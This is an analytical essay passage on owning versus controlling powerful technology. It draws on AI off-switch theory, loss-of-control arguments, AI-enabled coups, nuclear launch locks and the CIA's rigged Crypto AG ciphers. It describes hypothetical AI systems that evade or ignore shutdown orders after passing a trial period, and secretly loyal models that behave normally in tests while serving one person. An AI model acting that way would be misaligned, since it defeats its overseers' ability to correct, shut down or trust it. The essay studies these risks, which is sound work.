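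### When the agent is wrong about its owner

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know what its owner wants, but it is correct about how likely each possibility is and how the owner's behaviour relates to it. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is meant for when something has gone wrong, and that the designers may have mistakenly given the robot false beliefs about its owner.

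In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to some owners and −50 to others, and the two kinds of owner are equally common. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong, so that the robot calculates the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error rates the risky action as better for both kinds of owner, so it takes that action whatever the owner says.

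This disaster happens 5% of the time, when a faulty robot has an owner whom the action harms. It lowers the owner's expected payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the owner can expect to lose by using the robot. Giving the owner an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot can infer which kind of owner it has from an order to shut down, but it still miscalculates what that owner wants.

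Carey then considered a robot that has to obey the switch. Its owner can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it does something else. The owner gains 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it, and the owner is no better off than with a robot that doesn't have to obey.

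One possible fix is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robot shuts down too and never does anything useful. Another is to compensate the robot for whatever it loses by being shut down, so that it is indifferent to shutdown. That works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

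A trial period may not help either. Suppose a robot follows orders until it has learned to predict them accurately, and then acts on its own judgement. If it can't tell shutting down apart from some other action, it could pass the trial and then ignore every order to shut down.

Carey wanted a small, separate shutdown mechanism, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system was full of errors. The owner of a data centre already has something like this, because the power supply is outside the model. But Carey also wanted the system to have no incentive to damage or evade the mechanism, and some incentive to preserve it. Owning the power supply doesn't ensure either. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later formally defined an agent that follows shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them. They proved that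 such an agent would shut down when appropriate and avoid harming its user.

Today's AI models do not contain an explicit formula for their owner's wishes, so these games cannot predict what they will do. Models have resisted being shut down in tests, but it is less clear how much such tests show about ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning it supported the concern but had serious limitations. None of the 19 studies was realistic enough for its results to carry over reliably to everyday use.

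This rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Studies with striking results attract more attention, so the selection may have overstated how much evidence there was. On the other hand, researchers cannot responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour. The review also covered systems available up to mid-2025, and much more capable ones now exist.

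### Systems that outpace their owners

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody will control superintelligence if companies keep developing it as they do now. Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the risks of advanced AI. He says that for meaningful human control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Owning the infrastructure helps most with shutting the system down and does little for the other four conditions.

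Aguirre expects a superintelligence to fail all five, for three reasons. Trying to control it would put people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs, they could not keep up with its decisions. And competition would push companies to hand over more and more work before they had good safeguards. Building a superintelligence first would then only "determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

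He illustrates the second reason with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. If the chief executive thinks about a question for an hour, the company waits 50 hours. One 40-hour week for the chief executive is 2,000 hours for the company, roughly a year of full-time work. Clark (2025) describes the analogy in *Import AI 435*, writing that the employees may mean well but develop ways of working around a boss who is hardly ever available. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found this "quite persuasive".

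AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are. A haulage firm that lets a program plan its routes still decides where the lorries go. But a route planner has a narrow task, whereas the slow chief executive has handed over hiring, negotiating with suppliers and reorganising the firm.

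Shareholders are perhaps a closer comparison. They know much less about a company than its managers do and may vote only once a year, yet many of them get what they want from it. Auditors, courts and rival managers help keep the managers honest, and they work about as fast as the managers do. A slow owner could similarly use fast AI systems to check other AI systems, but would need some reason to trust the checkers, which might share the faults of the systems they were checking.

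Aguirre's second reason also counts against the idea that alignment is enough for control. Suppose the slow chief executive's employees are all devoted and correctly guess what the executive would want. The executive gets good results but makes almost none of the decisions. If control over behaviour only requires the system to follow its owner's intentions, the executive has it. Aguirre also requires, among other things, that the owner can understand and overrule a decision. This matters most when owners change their minds, or would have objected to something had they known about it.

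He does leave open a technical route to a superintelligence that people could control. Developers would have to prove mathematically that their systems had certain properties, and then increase the systems' capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

Governments might make AI developers move faster. Some people in Washington want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, through a program like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that this plan assumes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever country builds it first. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that this assumption makes the risk greater.

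They first argue that losing control of an AI system could have severe consequences. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. If that country lost control of the system, its military could not protect it.

The second point is that the conditions needed for a decisive advantage also make losing control of the AI more likely. If AI improved gradually, rival countries could keep up, steal the technology or attack the project before it was finished. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, perhaps because AI systems take over AI research. During such a jump, control methods that worked on weaker systems might stop working, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race would also encourage developers to move people and computers from safety work to making the system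 more powerful.

Someone who expects AI to improve slowly can reject the whole argument, but then loses this reason for racing. A better reply is that a country might accept the risk because it fears its rival more. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

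They answer that both countries could hold back. They give this outcome an illustrative value of 10 for each country. If both race, each gets 1, and if only one races, it gets 2 while the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is more than one in nine. The threshold would be higher if racing alone were worth more than 2, and the people who want to race believe that it is.

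Katzke and Futerman argue that only a few rich countries that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories would have the resources for the first superintelligence project. Owning this infrastructure would help determine who could start such a project, but would not ensure that the owner could control the resulting system.

### Relying on institutions as well as training

Other researchers doubt that the choice is between perfect alignment and disaster. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine how soon AI has its main effects. They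 call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

On this view, an owner doesn't need to understand a model's weights or be sure what it will do if other arrangements limit the damage. The bank could let its model write letters but require an employee to approve any payment. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand will survive a faulty AI system, whether the fault came from the developer, the host or an attacker.

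In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) had already agreed on some of this with people who expected AI to advance much faster. Because nobody had solved alignment, they wrote, safety could not depend on training alone. They wanted developers to disclose more and accept independent audits, and governments to track AI better. They also wanted to keep AI from running critical systems on its own and from improving itself unmonitored.

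This works well against many of the failures owners face today. An audit can find a hidden problem, and a rule requiring human approval still applies when an AI system has misunderstood its instructions. It is a weaker answer to Aguirre's argument, because auditors and regulators would be as slow as his chief executive. They would have to restrict AI systems before they became too fast to supervise, and persuade competing companies and countries to accept the delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect society to have more time for this than Aguirre does.

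### Whom an aligned system serves

If alignment works, ownership becomes more important again. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained one danger of this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this protection, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems that obey.

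The danger is greatest if these systems are loyal to one person. A head of state might openly insist that military AI follow all of his or her orders, even illegal ones. The head of an AI company might have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others could respond.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warned of secret loyalties. Somebody at an AI company might train a model to behave normally in tests while working for that person's interests. If AI systems were doing most of the company's research, they could pass the loyalty on to later models with few people noticing. A government might then buy these models and run them on its own chips in its own data centres. It would be able to turn the machines off, but the models would follow somebody else, and the government might not find out until a coup was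 under way.

A secretly loyal model is well aligned with the person who gave it that loyalty, so this case supports both sides of the argument about ownership. Whoever shapes the model's behaviour has the decisive power, but that person probably got the chance to shape it by owning or running the company that trained the model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also wanted several groups to share access to the most powerful systems, so that no one person could use them alone. Katzke and Futerman likewise compared superintelligence to soldiers, who people may hope will refuse illegal orders. A system that refused such orders would need to put some moral or constitutional principles above its operator's instructions. Its owner would have less control over it, which would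 make the public safer.

Somebody still has to choose an AI's principles. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asks whether AI should follow the company that made it, the person using it, the government or its own values. He was responding to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Ben Thompson, responding to the same dispute, thought elected leaders should have the final say. Patel rejects complete control by either companies or the government. He thinks AI is especially useful for mass surveillance, and that a government that controlled it could do even worse things.

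Patel would rather rely on political norms, like the taboo that developed after 1945 against using nuclear weapons, and on competition between several centres of power. Competition would make it harder for one company or government to decide what everybody's AI may do. It would also give each competitor a reason to delegate more work to its AI systems, and sooner, which is one way Aguirre expects people to lose control of them.

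## Nuclear weapons: possession, launch codes and the plan for international ownership

Governments have had to decide separately who owns nuclear weapons, who keeps them and who can set them off. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to weapons already on its allies' runways. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more nuclear warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China had combined, but it could not launch them.

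### A plan to own everything dangerous

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They argued that the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it.

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that had to turn this into an American proposal. The committee relied on five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* came out in March 1946.

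The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check that countries complied. A reactor that produces heat for a power station also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, and the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require much the same work until a late stage. A country could therefore do most of the work for a bomb openly and legally, and inspectors would have to guess whether it intended to build one.

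The consultants estimated that guarding a single plant that separated bomb-grade uranium would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and might not recognise new kinds of equipment. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

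Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, which would own and run everything they classed as intrinsically dangerous: uranium and thorium mining, the plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

Ownership would make inspection much simpler. If anyone may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to establish its purpose, but if only the Authority may do so, any other mine is itself a violation, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a "red light".

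The consultants also wanted the Authority to own reactors so that it would understand them. Aghion and Tirole's later distinction between formal and real authority fits this reasoning well. A body that only inspected would have the formal authority to overrule the people running the plants but would know less than they did. An Authority that built reactors and did its own research would have a better chance of noticing when somebody else was breaking the rules.

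But the Authority would have had no army, and its plants would have stood in countries that did. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that a government might seize them. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain too much by seizing those within its borders, and treating any seizure as a warning that let other countries prepare. The Authority would therefore have controlled access to a plant only while the host country respected its ownership.

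The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would have given countries clearer warning, but it would also have enabled some of them to make a bomb faster.

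### Why nobody handed over the plants

Baruch kept the idea of an international owner, though his phrase "managerial control or ownership" was looser, and he added punishments for countries that broke the atomic agreement. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in these cases because a country that could block its own punishment would have little to fear.

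The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have had the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

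Acheson's consultants had reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. This was a good argument for the plan in Washington, but it presumably made Moscow less willing to accept it.

Stalin's papers suggest that he cared about the negotiations, but not that he would have accepted the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried that Soviet proposals looked weak without any international control, and that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to add permanent inspection bodies. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and knew that Truman would not give up American bombs either.

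The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

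No such authority ever existed, so nobody knows whether it could have kept control of its plants. The consultants' case against inspection, however, has been partly tested. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, relies on the methods they rejected, according to an account of the report by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances, export controls and the expense of a bomb have helped, but inspection has done better than the consultants expected.

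### American bombs on allied runways

By 1960 the United States had placed many of its nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law required it to keep custody of the warheads, while the allies supplied many of the aircraft, missiles and crews that would deliver them. In November and December of that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how custody worked in practice.

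Chet Holifield, who led the group, wrote to President Kennedy in February 1961 about a "fictional" system of custody (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). At one base in West Germany, American bombs were attached to German fighter-bombers. A senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised an American soldier there to shoot at the bombs if he thought someone was about to misuse them (National Security Archive, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, 2014).

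Conditions had not improved much by April 1962, when a State Department observer toured allied bases and wrote *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a typical Jupiter site, three missiles stood upright with warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. Allied soldiers controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. Usually one American walked inside the fence watching the warheads, while an American officer in the launch van wore the keys needed to prepare the missiles for firing.

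The observer thought that a determined ally could get the officer out of the way, reach the electrical circuit and launch a Jupiter missile. The Americans could reach their own warheads only if allied crews lowered the missile to the ground. They could stop a launch by shooting holes in the missile to drain its fuel, or by damaging the equipment in the van with a grenade, but neither would have kept the warhead out of the wrong hands. The observer concluded that American custody of the warheads was "essentially symbolic" and that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons they wanted to use.

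The United States owned these warheads by law and by treaty and kept its own people beside them, but it still could not be sure that it controlled whether anyone used them.

### A lock inside the weapon

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had advised the congressional group, suggested an electronic device whose master control the Americans would keep. Holifield recalled at a hearing in September 1962 that they had worried about somebody seizing the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962)). Engineers called the device a permissive link, and later a permissive action link, or PAL.

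Kennedy ordered PALs on 6 June 1962 for all nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands in Europe, including those held by American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order and a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that explains how the locks would work. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical switch, and the weapon would not operate until the switch received the right number. On bombs that could not easily take the switch, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. The plugs would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

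Wiesner listed four things that a PAL might do, in order of difficulty:

- protect a weapon against a single deranged person
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had captured it.

He thought the available locks would work well against a deranged person and would deter troops from acting without permission. They could not fully protect a captured weapon, since people with enough time might bypass the lock. He wanted further research on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Later PALs could disable a weapon after too many wrong codes.

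A permissive action link (PAL) let a country hold a nuclear weapon without being able to fire it. A German squadron could keep the bomb on its own aircraft, guard it and practise with it, while an American headquarters kept the code that unlocked it. The squadron was like a company that hosts an AI system on its machines while someone else controls access. Apple has similar control over the Siri software on Google's machines.

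The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still lacked the locks during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Kennedy had orders sent to the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without presidential permission.

### Always and never

Military commanders did not object to locks on weapons that foreigners might seize, but they were much less happy about locks on their own weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that American forces might find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters" or a failure of communications. His concern was plausible, since the committee had found one base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris.

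The political scientist Peter Feaver called this difficulty the always/never dilemma. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) summarises it as a requirement that weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without a legal order. Almost anything that helps with one of these goals makes the other harder. Giving every squadron the code means they can still launch if a headquarters is destroyed, but many more people could then start a war. If only the president has the code, a single missile strike might leave the whole force unable to launch.

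Wiesner dealt with this by letting commanders choose where to keep the number. A high headquarters could hold it in quiet times and release it in a crisis to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use as it had been before the lock was added, but also no safer than it had been then.

Giving too much priority to ensuring that weapons always launch when ordered can also undermine control over them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the president had full legal authority over the locks, but they gave him no extra control.

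Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal or political authority to launch nuclear weapons from the physical ability to do so. In most nuclear states, a president or prime minister has the authority to order a launch, while people much lower in the chain of command have the ability to carry it out. A permissive action link (PAL) and a rule that two people must act together each take part of that ability away from the people near the weapon. Most nuclear states claim to have some form of two-person rule.

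Political leaders wanted both halves of the always/never dilemma met completely. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that military commands had therefore been "asked to do the impossible" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He thought they had done it less well than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

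### Ukraine's inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory: 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Heavy bombers based in Ukraine had several hundred more for their cruise missiles, which brought the total to about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads. The Soviet army also left a few thousand short-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but those went to Russia by May 1992.

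Moscow controlled the launch codes. In an agreement of 30 December 1991, Russia promised that its president would use the weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other new states with strategic missiles on their soil. This gave Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, a formal veto, but he did not have the codes to launch a missile himself.

Ukraine had the missiles and their silos. During 1992 it took over the administration of the strategic forces on its territory, and many of their officers swore loyalty to Ukraine. In July 1993 its parliament declared that the country owned the weapons, but Ukraine still could not fire them.

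Ukraine might eventually have been able to gain control of the weapons. Mariana Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Ukraine lacked operational control but had the scientists and industry to establish it, if the country had been willing to accept the political and economic consequences. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the Soviet Union's most powerful missiles, and engineers in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. Ukraine also had its own territory and potentially years to work, whereas rebels who seize a bomb have perhaps a few hours to defeat its lock before somebody attacks them.

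To control the arsenal, Ukraine would have had to maintain it as well as get past the codes. Warheads need regular servicing and eventually replacement, and Ukraine had no factory for making them and no plant for producing bomb material. Its economy was collapsing, and both Russia and the United States wanted it to give up the weapons. If Ukraine had kept them, it might have ended up isolated and short of money, with warheads that were slowly becoming unsafe.

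In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American financial help and security assurances. Britain, Russia, Ukraine and the United States signed those assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

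In the Budapest Memorandum, the other three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use or threaten force against it except in self-defence, and not to put economic pressure on it for their own advantage. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless Ukraine joined a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies. They would ask the United Nations Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and would consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

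Nobody promised to defend Ukraine with troops. The Security Council was a weak remedy against Russia, which has a veto there. Baruch had warned about this problem with the veto in 1946. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

It is far from certain that Ukraine would have survived an attempt to take control of its weapons, which weakens the argument some people make that it should have kept them. Holding weapons it couldn't fire still gave Ukraine something to trade, much as owning Colossus 1 gives SpaceX something to bargain with. The codes gave Russia control in the short run, but over a longer period they would have protected Russia only if Ukraine had found it too difficult or too costly to replace the system that used them.

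### Chips, bombs and an international owner for AI

In January 2026, while the American government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Dario Amodei said at Davos, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Stratechery quoted the interview, and Ben Thompson built his argument about state power on the comparison. It conveys how much Amodei thinks is at stake, but a chip is a poor match for a warhead because it isn't a weapon by itself. A buyer of chips also needs power, engineers, data and a great deal of training to produce a dangerous AI system, and could use the same chips for harmless work such as weather forecasting.

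Uranium is a better comparison for AI infrastructure. Acheson's consultants wanted to control ore and reactors because the same materials and machines served peaceful and military purposes, and nobody could reliably tell from outside which purpose was intended. Limits on chip exports follow a similar logic, but one country decides who may buy the chips, and the chips have no common owner.

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be good for humanity, and it wants AI agreements designed to make giving up sovereignty easier. The blogger Signore Galilei, discussing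 superintelligence in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suspects that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The record since 1946 favours the blogger's view, since countries adopted partial measures rather than a monopoly.

If governments did agree this time, and an international authority owned every large data centre, the "red light" would work fairly well. A privately built site with 200,000 chips is hard to hide, and inspectors would not need to know what its owner planned to do with it. The authority could decide who trained large models, and it would learn a lot from running the machines.

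An international owner of data centres would have more trouble controlling models that already existed. Ukraine had no warheads after the last train carried them out, but a developer that handed over a model's weights could keep a copy on a few disks, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. As with a stolen model, owning the data centres would do little to stop someone from running that copy on a small scale.

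Thompson also argues that, unlike the bomb, AI can be defended against. He expects AI to be the best protection against other AI, so he thinks spreading it widely is safer than keeping it in a few hands. If he is right, one of the three reasons for international control in 1945 does not apply to AI. For some dangers, such as software that finds security holes, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. It is less clear how AI would help against an engineered disease that was already spreading.

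### What a lock cannot settle

A warhead does nothing until someone sets it off. An authorised explosion is physically the same as an unauthorised one, and engineers can roughly predict its effects. The people in charge therefore need to control only whether, when and where the warhead explodes. Although it would work equally well for an enemy, a good lock and control over the missile's target are enough.

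An AI agent takes many further steps after it is unlocked. Suppose a company lets an agent reorganise its accounts, which takes 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one the company would have forbidden. If the errors are independent, the chance that a job contains none of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Roughly one job in ten will therefore include a forbidden step, even though the company owned the computers, authorised the job and kept the password to itself. Having a manager approve every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

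The word "never" is also harder to define for an agent, because it covers everything the owner would object to, foreseen or not, rather than the single event of a warhead detonating without a valid order. A more cautious agent will refuse or delay some work that the owner wanted. This is a version of the always/never dilemma, but the balance depends on how the agent judges each situation as well as on who has the code.

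Wiesner's four aims all concerned threats from people: a deranged individual, disobedient troops, an ally or a thief. An AI company needs protection against the same threats, and locks on its weights and data centres can provide much of it. But Wiesner could assume that a bomb would not try to open its own lock. The designer of a capable agent may not be able to assume this, because the agent might look for a way around its off switch, as Carey's robot does.

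Nuclear forces have always had something like an alignment problem with their crews. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime. They doubt that such resistance would be reliable, since military discipline exists to make people follow orders, especially in a crisis. An owner of nuclear weapons depends on crews to fire when they should but hesitate when something is badly wrong, and governments select, train and watch them with this in mind.

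If an AI system took over part of a crew's work, its developer would have to build that judgement into it. The rule that two people must act together would also offer less protection if copies of the same model replaced both people, because the copies may well misread a message in the same way, while two officers are unlikely to go mad at the same time.

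## Encryption: machines controlled by those who designed them

A cipher machine is meant to keep outsiders from reading its owner's messages, but it can seem to work well for years while the people who designed it read them. More than 120 countries bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The CIA secretly owned the company from 1970, jointly with West German intelligence until the 1990s.

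### A company with secret owners

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, had made a fortune from a portable cipher machine for the US Army in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he informally agreed not to sell his best new machines to countries the United States wanted to spy on. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960 and paid him for the lost sales.

Until the mid-1960s, the Americans had only withheld good machines. Then electronics began to replace gears, and Hagelin's engineers needed outside help. According to the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, designed the cipher for the company's first electronic model.

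In June 1970, as Hagelin prepared to retire, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's involvement. Executives let the company's engineers believe that designs supplied from outside came from the German company Siemens.

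Crypto AG sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. The CIA and the BND argued about who counted as friendly, because the Americans also wanted to read the messages of NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, gives examples of what the agencies learned. The NSA read the messages Egypt's president sent home during the Camp David peace talks in 1978. After Iranian militants took American hostages in 1979, President Carter often asked the NSA's director how Tehran was reacting, and the director could answer about 85% of the time. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentine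 messages.

The Crypto Museum reports that around 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines whose design it or the Germans had influenced. It could read about 7% of those it intercepted from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control. In both cases, customers owned the machines and kept them in their own embassies and barracks. Gretag's customers may have been more careful, and the CIA historians who recorded the operation had reason to make it look good, but these two factors could hardly explain the whole gap.

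The buyers controlled access to the machines and their use. They could lock the machines away, switch them off and choose what to send. The agencies could not send orders through a customer's machine, and they still had to intercept its messages. The agencies controlled only whether the encryption kept those messages secret from them, but secrecy was the reason customers bought the machines.

Owning the company helped the agencies, but the NSA had already designed one of the company's ciphers five years before the purchase. Ownership also did not ensure that the staff would build what the owners wanted. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired a weakness in machines that Syria used, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive dismissed him in 1977, which infuriated the CIA and NSA because a dismissed employee might talk. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known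 about the arrangement and had chosen to leave. The company then hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who designed a cipher the NSA could not break. Managers noticed after the factory had built 50 machines with it, and they sold those machines to banks.

The BND withdrew after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in March 1992. Bühler knew nothing about the secret owners, but after his release he told journalists about his suspicions. The German government feared a scandal. The BND agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA and handed over the shares in June 1994, for about $17 million. The CIA kept the company until 2018 and then sold off what was left. On 11 February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation, using internal CIA and BND histories.

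### How a designer can weaken a cipher

An electronic cipher machine of this kind turned a short secret key into a long stream of bits, ones and zeros that were supposed to look random. It then combined each bit of the message with a bit of the stream, giving 0 if the two were the same and 1 if they differed. The scrambled text was *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where *m* is the message, *k* is a stretch of the stream, and ⊕ is this operation. The receiver's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and undid the scrambling.

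The stream must not repeat. If a machine uses the same stretch for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the scrambled texts and the stream cancels out:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

This leaves two ordinary messages laid over each other, and a codebreaker can separate them by guessing likely words.

Many machines made their stream with shift registers, each of which holds a row of bits. At each step the oldest bit leaves as output, the others move up, and the machine fills the empty place by combining bits from chosen positions. If a four-bit register starts with 0001 and the machine combines the oldest bit with the second oldest, the stream repeats after 15 bits. If a single wire is moved so that the machine combines the oldest with the third oldest, the stream repeats after only six (000101, 000101).

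Real machines used longer and more complicated registers, so a customer would not notice the repetition by eye. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a skilled designer could make a stream that seemed endless and random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. The Daily Herald reports that such design changes sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds.

### Why inspection did not reveal the weakness

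A customer could run statistical tests on a machine's output, but the agencies' rules required a rigged cipher to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", according to the BND history quoted in the Daily Herald. The rules also required the weakness to be easy to pass off as a mistake if somebody found it.

Some customers did find flaws. Italy and Egypt had discovered a weakness in Crypto AG's first electronic model by 1976, and Argentina's navy found one in a newer model in 1979. Both times the company supplied a stronger cipher that the NSA could still break. The customers didn't learn that the flaws were deliberate, and they relied on Crypto AG to fix them.

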